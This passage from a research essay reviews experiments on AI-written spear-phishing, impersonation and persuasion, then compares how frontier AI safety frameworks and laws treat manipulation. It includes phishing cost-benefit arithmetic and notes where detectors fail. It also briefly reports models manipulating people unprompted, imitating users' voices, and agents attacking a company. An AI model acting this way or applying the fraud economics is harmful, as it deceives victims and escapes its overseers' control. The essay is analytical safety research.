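| High | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| All three groups | 10.4% | 5.9% |

On these figures, personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.8, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 to 2.5. The effect is still large, but it almost disappeared among the people with the most information online. Czybik and colleagues suggest that a model with a long profile paraphrases more and uses fewer of the details, but the differences they measured are small. A typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. People with long public profiles may also get more unsolicited conference invitations and have learned to ignore them.

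More data about the recipient didn't make these emails work better, although the imitations that Shi and colleagues built improved considerably with more data about the sender.

### An email from the boss

Only one of these field experiments used a sender whom the recipient knew. For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2025), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues worked with security staff at a large American university to send 9,129 employees emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation. In real lateral phishing, a criminal takes over one employee's account and uses it to email colleagues.

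About a third of the employees got an email from their supervisor about professional development. Another third got one from a university address about glasses for a solar eclipse, and the rest got a job offer from a colleague they didn't know. GPT-4 wrote one version of each email, and a communications professional wrote the other.

| Apparent sender and topic | Clicked (human / GPT-4) | Entered data (human / GPT-4) |
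|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, professional development | 21.7% / 21.3% | 10.6% / 11.1% |
| University address, eclipse glasses | 6.7% / 10.3% | 2.5% / 4.2% |
| Unfamiliar colleague, job offer | 4.5% / 4.8% | 1.2% / 0.9% |

This is better evidence that a model can match a person, because the margin of error on the difference for the supervisor's email is only about 3 points either way. But it compares only one text by each author, and the researchers had first edited the professional's emails to make them more like GPT-4's in subject, urgency and personalisation. Matching a communications professional may also be easier than matching an expert in phishing.

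The apparent sender seems to matter much more than the actual author. People clicked on the supervisor's email 4.6 times as often as on the unfamiliar colleague's, and entered data about ten times as often. Some of this difference must be due to the topic. Fake job offers were the most common phishing scam at that university, whereas supervisors do write about professional development, and some recipients had discussed it with theirs earlier that day. Separating the two effects would require sending the same request from both senders.

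GPT-4 couldn't have copied the supervisors' style, because the researchers only asked it for a generic email from a supervisor. More than one in five people clicked anyway. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 completed a questionnaire. On average, these 34 strongly agreed that the internal address had influenced their trust (4.77 out of 5) and agreed less that urgency had (3.43).

This supports the view that the quality of an imitation doesn't determine the harm. A fraudster who controls Ruth's real account may not need to sound like her, at least in the first message. Matching her style probably matters more if he writes from an unknown number, or if the bookkeeper replies and they start chatting.

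### When workplace details help

A fraudster can also mention Ruth without pretending to be her. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to give their name, workplace, job and responsibilities, and to name a coworker and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote each of them phishing emails at four levels of detail. The least detailed mentioned only the workplace, and the most detailed could use everything. The participants, who knew the emails were fake, rated how convincing they were and chose what they would do in response.

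Each extra level of detail raised the rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of choosing to click by 28%. The most detailed emails were three levels above the least detailed, which roughly doubles the odds ($1.28^3 \approx 2.1$). If 20% of people would click on the least detailed email, about 34% would click on the most detailed.

The workers' explanations suggest why Francia and colleagues found a fairly modest average effect. Emails were more believable when their details matched someone's job and routine, but less believable when the details were wrong or vague, or when the request came through a channel the workplace wouldn't normally use. An email that congratulates a bookkeeper on a project he left in March is probably less convincing than one that mentions no project. The workers had also supplied the details themselves, so GPT-4o had better information than a web search would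 usually provide.

Emails from a named person who mentioned a coworker did better than emails from a department. However, GPT-4o chose the senders, so the two kinds of email may have differed in other ways. Mentioning a coworker also falls short of impersonating one, because writing "Ruth suggested I contact you" requires knowing Ruth's name but not her style, memories or opinions. In addition, participants only reported what they would do, and people who know an email is fake may not predict their own behavior well.

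### What a click costs and earns

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on searches and computing for 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each. At their click rate, that is about 30 cents per click. The expert needed about 29 minutes per click, which would cost about $17 at the average American wage and just over $1 at the global average. His emails were more than twice as likely to get a click, but a criminal with thousands of targets would usually prefer the program.

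Generic email is cheaper still. Heiding and colleagues estimate that spammers spend about 1 cent per email on new web addresses, because filters soon block the old ones. If that cent is added to both kinds of email, each click costs about 38 cents with AI-personalised email and 17 cents with generic email, using the click rates of people who had public information available. On these numbers, personalisation is worth the extra cost mainly when targets are scarce, such as the few people at a company who can approve a transfer.

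Heiding and colleagues go further and estimate a phisher's profit. Let $p$ be the chance of a click, $q$ the chance that a click leads to money, $m$ the money, $C$ the cost of sending one email, $t$ the hours of work it takes and $w$ what the phisher could earn per hour in an ordinary job. Then

$$\text{extra profit per hour} = \frac{pqm - C}{t} - w.$$

With $q$ at 2.35%, $m$ at $136 and American wages, the study finds that full automation earns about $66 an hour more than an ordinary job, while phishing by human experts earns $31 less. It also says AI could make phishing up to fifty times as profitable.

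Those figures depend heavily on assumptions. Nobody has good data on $q$, so the researchers used a marketing figure, 2.35%, which is the median rate at which clicks turn into sales. At their lowest value for $q$, 0.6%, full automation also does worse than an ordinary American job. They count 30 minutes of work for each recipient of the expert email, although the experts sent the same email to everyone in the group. Spreading 30 minutes over the 24 recipients would turn the experts' $31 shortfall into a gain of about $48.

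They also use the 54% click rate from their own experiment. At a rate of 10%, which is closer to what Czybik and colleagues measured, full automation would earn $18 an hour less than an average American job, though still $14 more than the global average wage. A phisher would need about 70,000 targets, rather than about 10,000, to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building the program. Automation surely makes spear-phishing cheaper, but the size of the gain is mostly guesswork.

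The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of when imitating Ruth would be worth it. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their imitators for less than $5 each. If a fraudster spent $5 and wrote to fifty of her contacts, the imitation would cost 10 cents per contact. A click is worth $qm$, or about $3.20, so the imitation would only have to raise the click rate by about 3 percentage points to pay for itself. This leaves out the cost of stealing her messages, which is probably much larger. A fraudster who got them by breaking into her account could also just write to her contacts from that account.

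Defenders can also automate the detection of phishing. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 363 phishing emails, and it flagged 97% of them, including all the AI-written ones. It raised no false alarms on 18 genuine emails, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. The choice of model matters, since GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment with 101 people. Screening a thousand emails with newer models would cost between $3 and $9. However, Claude often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, and the address would look normal on an email from Ruth's own account.

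### From a click to a loss

In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, 463 of the 1,052 people who clicked (44%) went on to enter data. Half of those who clicked on the supervisor's email entered data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the unfamiliar colleague's job offer. Comparing clicks alone would therefore understate the advantage of a trusted sender.

Some people click on phishing emails without being convinced by them. Czybik and colleagues asked people who had clicked on the AI's personalised emails how much they had suspected something was wrong, and the average rating was 3.6 out of 5. Curiosity was the highest-rated motive for clicking. However, fewer than twenty people answered, and they had just learned that the email was a phishing test, so some may have exaggerated their earlier suspicions.

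Not clicking is also ambiguous. In the study by Bethany and colleagues, about half the employees never opened the email, so they can't have rejected its text. This matters when comparing writers, because the quality of the writing can only affect people who read it.

The larger problem in applying these experiments to Ruth's bookkeeper is that none of them measured whether people would make a payment. Invoice fraud needs a payment rather than a click on a link, and paying takes longer, which gives him more chances to notice a strange account number or ring Ruth. The closest action the experiments recorded was entering a password, which most people do several times a day without thinking.

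## Whether a borrowed identity makes a message more persuasive

If the bookkeeper pays an invoice because he thinks Ruth asked him to, he is wrong about who sent the message, but his opinions haven't changed. He already thought he should pay what Ruth approves. Persuading him would mean changing his mind about something else, such as whether the firm should drop a supplier he likes. One way to tell the two apart is by what he still believes after learning that the message was fake. He would try to cancel the payment at once, but he might still distrust the supplier, especially if the message gave reasons.

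Fraud cases and phishing click rates are evidence about getting people to act on a false belief. There is less evidence on whether a borrowed identity also changes people's opinions.

### Why Ruth's word should count for more

A psychology textbook from Macmillan defines a source's credibility as how expert and trustworthy the audience thinks the source is. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks there is a 20% chance that a supplier is close to bankruptcy, and then gets a message saying that it is. He should multiply his existing odds by how many times more likely the sender is to say this if it's true than if it's false, as with the forensic examiner's likelihood ratio.

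Suppose a man thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and then gets a message making that claim from Ruth, whom he knows. If Ruth would make the claim 80% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, her message should raise his estimate to 67%. If the figures for a stranger are 50% and 40%, the same message from a stranger should raise it only to 24%. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that Ruth's message comes from an impostor who would make the claim whether or not it was true, it should raise his estimate only to about 52%. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that an imitation can persuade without being perfect, and that even a little suspicion takes away much of the benefit.

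The textbook also notes that people are harder to persuade when they have been warned that someone will try to change their mind about something they care about. A remark from Ruth during a chat about lunch carries no such warning, unlike an advertisement, which is obviously meant to persuade. Her name should matter much less, though, if the message includes evidence the bookkeeper can judge for himself, such as the supplier's accounts.

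### Messages from real people

A 1993 review of older experiments, *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, found that changing the source explained an average of about 9% of the variation in people's responses, a correlation of 0.3. That is a respectable effect for psychology, but the average includes only studies that reported a significant effect, so the true figure is probably lower.

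In an experiment in Indonesia, 46 celebrities and organisations with 7.8 million Twitter followers let researchers post messages promoting vaccination from their accounts at random (*When Celebrities Speak*). A later paper on the experiment, *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023), reports that users were 72% more likely to like or pass on a celebrity's message than a similar one without a celebrity's name. About two thirds of the effect came from the celebrity appearing as the author instead of passing on somebody else's words. However, people can like or pass on a message without believing it. In phone surveys, people who had been randomly exposed to the campaign held fewer false beliefs, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the famous names from that of the campaign as a whole.

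Friends may have a larger effect on what people do. *Friend-to-Friend Texting Increases Voter Turnout* (Schein, 2020) reports that reminders people texted to their friends through an app raised those friends' turnout in the 2018 American midterm elections by 8 percentage points. VoteAmerica's *2018 cold sms overview* put the effect of an organisation's standard unsolicited text at 0.5 points. The two experiments involved different voters and messages, so friendship may not explain the whole gap. A reminder to vote also mostly gets people to do something they already approve of, so it is closer to asking a bookkeeper to pay an invoice than to changing his politics.

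### Fabricated politicians

Most deepfake experiments don't test whether an impersonator can exploit people's trust in the person being imitated. Typically, the politician in the video says something disgraceful, and the researchers ask whether viewers believe it and think less of him. A fraudster imitating Ruth, by contrast, wants the bookkeeper to keep trusting Ruth.

For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) worked with a professional actor and industry partners to make videos of invented scandals, and compared them with the same kind of misinformation in text and audio. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that over 40% of a representative American sample believed the scandals, but video was no more convincing than text or audio. The videos damaged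 attitudes to the politician about as much as other fake news or an attack advertisement did.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, got a different result with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged reputations, but text-only fakes did not. An Irish experiment comparing text, audio and video seems closer to the first result, since PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that the deepfakes may not have been more effective than plain text. Seeing and hearing a politician may therefore add to the effect of a written claim, but not reliably.

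Doubting a fake doesn't fully protect people from it. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of deepfake experiments, describes one in which a deepfake lowered viewers' opinions of a politician even though they didn't rate it as credible. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes experiments in which deepfakes still influenced people despite warnings. The experiments compared the deepfakes with real videos using the same script, and with a version in which noise hid the important words.

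Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* pooled experiments in which people received a message along with a reason to distrust its source. Under some conditions, the message persuaded them more later than it had at first. A common explanation is that people remember the argument and forget why they doubted it. If a bookkeeper forms a bad opinion of a supplier because of a message faked in a colleague's name, he might therefore still hold that opinion after learning that the colleague never wrote to him, although these experiments didn't involve impersonating anyone's colleague.

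### The same AI text under different labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the source. The researchers had GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four little-known policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message, which was labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The human expert label therefore gave the message a false identity, but not that of a specific person.

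The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Messages with the human label raised it by 1.0 point more than those with the AI label (95% interval −0.8 to 2.9), and messages with the AI label had almost the same effect as those with no label. About nine in ten people who saw the human label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the small difference. Older participants were an exception, as the human label seemed to add about 3 points for them.

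*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, includes less reassuring results. In one experiment, people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially if the human was supposedly an expert. In another, people liked AI-written vaccine messages less when they were labelled as coming from an AI than when they were attributed to an authority such as the CDC, the American public health agency. But these findings are based on ratings, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political content don't always match its effect on them.

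The study's messages relied on evidence and logic, so readers could assess them without trusting anyone. If Ruth says a supplier is about to fail and gives no evidence, readers can only decide whether to trust her. Her name would probably matter more in that case than attribution to an anonymous expert did for student athletes.

### Do more capable models persuade better?

A borrowed name could also work together with a better argument. If writing better arguments depended mainly on general competence, persuasion under a false name would improve along with general intelligence rather than before it. The best evidence on this comes from experiments that varied model size, a rough stand-in for general competence.

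In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed 25,982 American adults either no message or a single message of 150 to 250 words, written by a human or one of 24 models. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. On the simplest fitted curve, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points, but a curve that flattened sooner fitted better. On the better-fitting curve, going from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion would add less than one point.

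Two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the most capable models tested. The larger models' main advantage seems to have been reliably writing coherent text on the right topic and for the right side. A model that can already do that has little left to gain from improving at it. But the test covered only one short message, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

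In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more in conversation than with a fixed message. The table uses the preprint's figures to show how much various changes added to persuasion.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
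|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation, all models | 1.59 |
| The same, among models with identical chat training | 1.83 |
| The same, among models with their developers' own chat training | 0.32 (could be chance) |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of an older version of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
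| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the recipient | 0.43 |

A reward model here is a second model trained on past conversations to predict how much a reply will change someone's mind. The persuading model writes at least a dozen replies, and the system sends the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a Llama model with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, the same level as the older GPT-4o, so training for persuasion can apparently make up for much of a model's lack of competence.

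Personalisation added less than almost anything else, and no version of it added more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found no significant benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages to their readers. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found none either. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, but the later study was much larger and better able to detect one.

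Making more factual claims did make models more persuasive, whereas Barnes had expected persuasion to rest mostly on rhetorical tactics. But accuracy fell as models made more claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on information, checkers rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### Beating human experts

Unlike the work above, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who persuade for a living. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three, participants rated a policy before and after the chat, and a control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

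The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat. The figure was 4.7 points for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament. Elite debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen the topics, reached 8.3. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

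In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity increased donations by about 7p on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21p. So the AI's advantage extends to action, at least where the stakes are tiny, but its effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy chats, its effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The donation effect had become undetectable by about four and a half months.

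These systems didn't impersonate anyone, and the participants didn't know their partners. Hackenburg and colleagues say the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, so their results bear on impersonation only indirectly, but one comparison is suggestive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and only matched that of the coached debaters. Under those limits, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants rated it 7.5 points more humanlike.

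An AI imitating Ruth in a chat window would have to accept the same limits on length and speed. Ruth doesn't send three hundred words in under a second, so the habits that made the AI more persuasive than any human in the experiment would give it away. It would still have roughly the persuasive power of a well-coached debating champion, plus whatever Ruth's name adds.

### One capability or two?

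Impersonation and persuasion both require fluent writing, but they look like separate capabilities. Imitating Ruth depends on information about her, while persuading strangers depends more on supplying many relevant claims. Fine-tuning on examples greatly improved the imitations built by Shi and colleagues, but fine-tuning on successful conversations barely improved persuasion. This comparison is imperfect because the persuasive examples came from AI models, so training on them may have added little.

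Small models can already do a fair amount of both impersonation and persuasion, which matters for the timing argument. But we can't simply add the results together, because Ruth's name might make the bookkeeper more receptive to a good argument, or it might make the argument unnecessary. None of these experiments compared the same message from the same model with and without a convincing impersonation of someone the recipient knew.

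Such an experiment could randomly vary the name on a message and its style. Let $N$ be 1 if the message carries the name of someone the reader knows and 0 if it carries a stranger's. Let $S$ be 1 if the model has rewritten it in the known person's style, keeping the same facts and arguments. The reader's opinion afterwards is then

$$A = a + bN + cS + dNS,$$

where $b$ is what the name adds on its own and $d$ is what a convincing imitation adds to the name. The term $c$ allows for the possibility that the person's style is simply more persuasive, whoever seems to be using it.

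If $b$ is large and $d$ is near zero, a stolen account is enough, and better imitation will change few additional minds. If $d$ is large, better imitation would make messages more persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people per label to detect a 3-point difference. If answers varied as much, detecting a $d$ of 3 points would take about 1,000 people in each of the four groups, each with an acquaintance willing to lend their name and messages. Researchers could also ask some readers to do something, then tell everyone the truth and check a month later which changes of opinion had lasted.

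## How frontier safety frameworks track persuasion and impersonation

None of the largest AI developers seems to have set a threshold for how well a model can imitate a particular person before it needs stronger safeguards. Some track persuasion, or used to, and most ban deceptive impersonation in their usage policies. Most thresholds concern specific dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, and usually not impersonation, so premise 4 of the argument about timing, that safeguards respond to general competence, is only roughly right.

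### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made persuasion one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI rated models from low to critical on each. For persuasion, low meant writing less persuasively than the average human, medium meant matching typical human writing, and high meant having as much influence as someone who could change a country's direction. A critical model could persuade "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests, according to the definition the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still high on any of the four risks after safeguards, and to stop developing one that was still critical.

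These levels measured how much a model's words could persuade people, regardless of who seemed to be speaking. A perfect imitation of Ruth asking for a routine payment might have scored low, because the bookkeeper doesn't need persuading to pay what Ruth approves.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion, and no model reached high. The 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the safety report published with the model, describes the tests behind its rating. GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which was barely enough to rate the model's text medium. OpenAI rated its voice low. In a survey of more than 3,800 Americans, audio clips of the model had 78% of the effect of human clips, and conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with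 a person.

The medium ratings probably made little practical difference. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A tracked capability has to meet five criteria. It must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must be large enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in that way, at that scale or for that cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

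OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit its criteria but doesn't assess it against each one. Impersonation fraud would clearly fail the severity criterion. The FBI recorded $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2024, which would have to grow about seventyfold to reach $200 billion, and much of that fraud probably involved no AI. It is less clear whether impersonation fraud meets the other criteria. Criminals impersonated executives long before 2021, but cloning a voice for a few dollars might count as net new because OpenAI's definition includes cost. It is also unclear whether the losses count as irremediable, since some victims get their money back, though often not all of it.

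OpenAI's other reason is that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It points to its work on C2PA, the standard for labelling the origin of files, and its support for state laws on the subject. It also says it bans political campaigning with its products, studies how its models persuade people, and investigates misuse such as influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). Most of these measures concern politics and would do little to protect the bookkeeper.

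A capability that fails the five criteria can still become a "research category", which commits OpenAI to studying the threat, developing tests and publishing summaries where feasible. Persuasion did not become one of these categories, though the long-range autonomy category mentions "successful social engineering attacks", which trick people into giving access or information. OpenAI might therefore pay attention under that category to a model that impersonated Ruth as one step in a long cyberattack, but the concern would be the model's ability to carry out the whole attack without human direction.

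Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, broadly liked the revision but criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. His criticism matters for impersonation because fine-tuning on someone's messages produced the best imitations in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. OpenAI still requires testing when a change, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, makes its earlier assessment out of date, but only for the capabilities it tracks.

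### Harmful manipulation returns without a threshold

Persuasion now also appears, as "harmful manipulation", in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists it as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control), but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

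The document's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns aimed at public opinion, which don't include a false invoice request from Ruth. The document also counts an incident as severe if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That threshold is far lower than the one in the 2025 framework, but the $108 million theft from the Italian bank Fideuram would still have had to be about nine times larger to reach it.

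After its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would further revise the Preparedness Framework. The changes it describes cover monitoring, alignment and security, but not persuasion. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI contains and monitors models during research, internal use and release. The company's attention has understandably moved to models that might break out of their test environments.

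### Google DeepMind's threshold and its tests

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the change as a response to models that could become persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still includes the threshold. A model reaches it if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to add severe harm.

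Before a model gets that far, it should reach an alert threshold, which prompts Google to investigate how close it is to the full one. If the model reaches the full threshold, Google recommends stronger protection against theft, including by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google also has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

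An impersonator could in principle reach this threshold, since the definition covers behaviour as well as beliefs. But Ruth's imitator mostly needs to create one false belief, that Ruth is writing, and then make an ordinary request. It is also unclear whether the definition covers a fraudster who has a model write an email and then sends it himself, because the bookkeeper never interacts with the model.

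Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, which seems to fit impersonation fraud better. So far Google has created such tiers only for weapons and for models that might undermine human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research group GovAI, supports the new tier but criticizes Google for not explaining how it distinguishes significant from severe harm for weapons.

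Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for manipulation. The company recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific and measured their opinions on a topic. Some then talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. The researchers then measured opinions again and asked whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

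They compared the two groups with an odds ratio. If $p_m$ is the share of people who sign after talking to the model and $p_f$ the share who sign after reading the flashcards, the ratio is

$$OR = \frac{p_m/(1-p_m)}{p_f/(1-p_f)}.$$

For example, if 33% sign after the conversation and 20% after the flashcards, the ratio is about 2. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but its difference from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't statistically significant, and neither came near the alert threshold. At most 421 people talked to each model, so the test could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points between them. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even without instructions to, but Google saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

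Google has since studied manipulation on a larger scale. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The topics included investments and dietary supplements, and the models were least effective on health. Success in one area didn't predict success in another, which is a good reason not to treat any of these results as a measure of impersonation. Nothing in King's summary suggests that a model posed as someone the participants knew. Google plans to study audio, video and AI agents next, which would bring its tests closer to the frauds that have worked.

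### Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the rest

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for persuasion. Since version 3.0 in February 2026, it has concentrated on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research. In a 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said nobody understood the capability well enough to include it. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), the company's own study with 3,832 participants, had found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between arguments written by Claude 3 Opus and those written by people.

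Anthropic deals with impersonation through its usage policy, which forbids using Claude to deceive people by posing as a real person or organisation. OpenAI and Google have similar bans. These rules allow a company to close a fraudster's account, but they don't require it to measure how well its models can imitate anyone.

Meta is an exception. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Framework* listed widespread economic damage from large-scale, long-running fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes of cyber risk. Meta promised to withhold a model that would significantly help someone cause such damage, and to stop developing one that would uniquely enable it. This is the closest a large developer has come to a threshold for impersonation fraud. However, the threshold concerns the damage rather than the quality of the imitation, and many scammers don't pose as anyone in particular.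 OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria, so companies using similar criteria can apparently reach different conclusions about fraud.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has changed its approach more than once. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, discusses two major categories of risk. The June 2026 version of xAI's framework names harmful manipulation as a separate domain, following the European rules. The only manipulation test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, is a game called MakeMeSay, which OpenAI devised. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself, and loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4.

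xAI reasons that a model that does badly at such a simple game is unlikely to be dangerously persuasive. That might be right for persuasion, but the game says almost nothing about impersonation. The target was a small version of Grok rather than a person, and steering a conversation towards a codeword is very different from sounding like Ruth. It is also unclear why a newer model did worse, and xAI doesn't explain it.

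*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. They include Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, but not ElevenLabs or other voice-cloning specialists. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk.

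### Published tests that come close to impersonation

The GPT-4o system card probably contains the best published test of a safeguard against impersonation. While testing the voice version, OpenAI found that the model occasionally continued a conversation in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. The company responded by restricting the model to a few preset voices recorded by actors. A separate program checks the output and stops the conversation if the voice differs too much from the chosen one.

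In OpenAI's tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms on English speech were false. It doesn't need to identify Ruth's voice because it only checks whether a voice differs from the approved one, so it works equally well for people whose voices it has never processed. The tests measured how well the safeguard worked, not how convincing the model's imitations would be without it. The safeguard also didn't restrict what the model said, so the model could still write Ruth's messages or read them aloud in a stock voice.

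The accidental imitations are modest evidence for premise 1. The model learned to copy a voice as a by-product of training on speech, though it was far less generally capable than current models.

OpenAI had already built Voice Engine, a model designed to clone a voice from a 15-second sample. In March 2024 it announced that only a small group of partners could use the model, citing the risk of misuse. The partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and OpenAI added a hidden watermark to the audio. It also urged banks to stop using voice checks for account access. OpenAI therefore held back a product because of impersonation, but it made that decision separately from its framework, not because the product had crossed a threshold.

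For text, the nearest equivalent is MakeMePay, which OpenAI used to test o1 and other models. One model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model playing the victim. Unlike most persuasion tests, the test measures whether the victim pays, but the con artist doesn't have to imitate anyone the victim knows. The model playing the victim also has no friends or relatives whose voices it knows well. No developer seems to have published a test like the one by Shi and colleagues, in which people judged imitations of their own acquaintances.

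### What the law requires

The European Union has the public rules that come closest to covering impersonation. The safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. The definition covers using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do. It emphasises long exchanges in which people don't know they are being influenced.

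This definition is broader than OpenAI's examples, and a fake message from one bank chief to another might fall within it. A message to Ruth's bookkeeper probably wouldn't, unless the same model was writing to an enormous number of bookkeepers. Developers who sign the code have to assess the risk and bring it to an acceptable level before release, but the code doesn't specifically require them to test imitations of real people. Signing is voluntary. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

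California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if it arises in one of a few ways. One of these is an AI system committing a crime, including theft by false pretences, without meaningful human oversight. An AI system that impersonated thousands of executives on its own and stole more than $1 billion could fall under the law. Every known large impersonation fraud has caused far less damage than that and appears to have been run by people.

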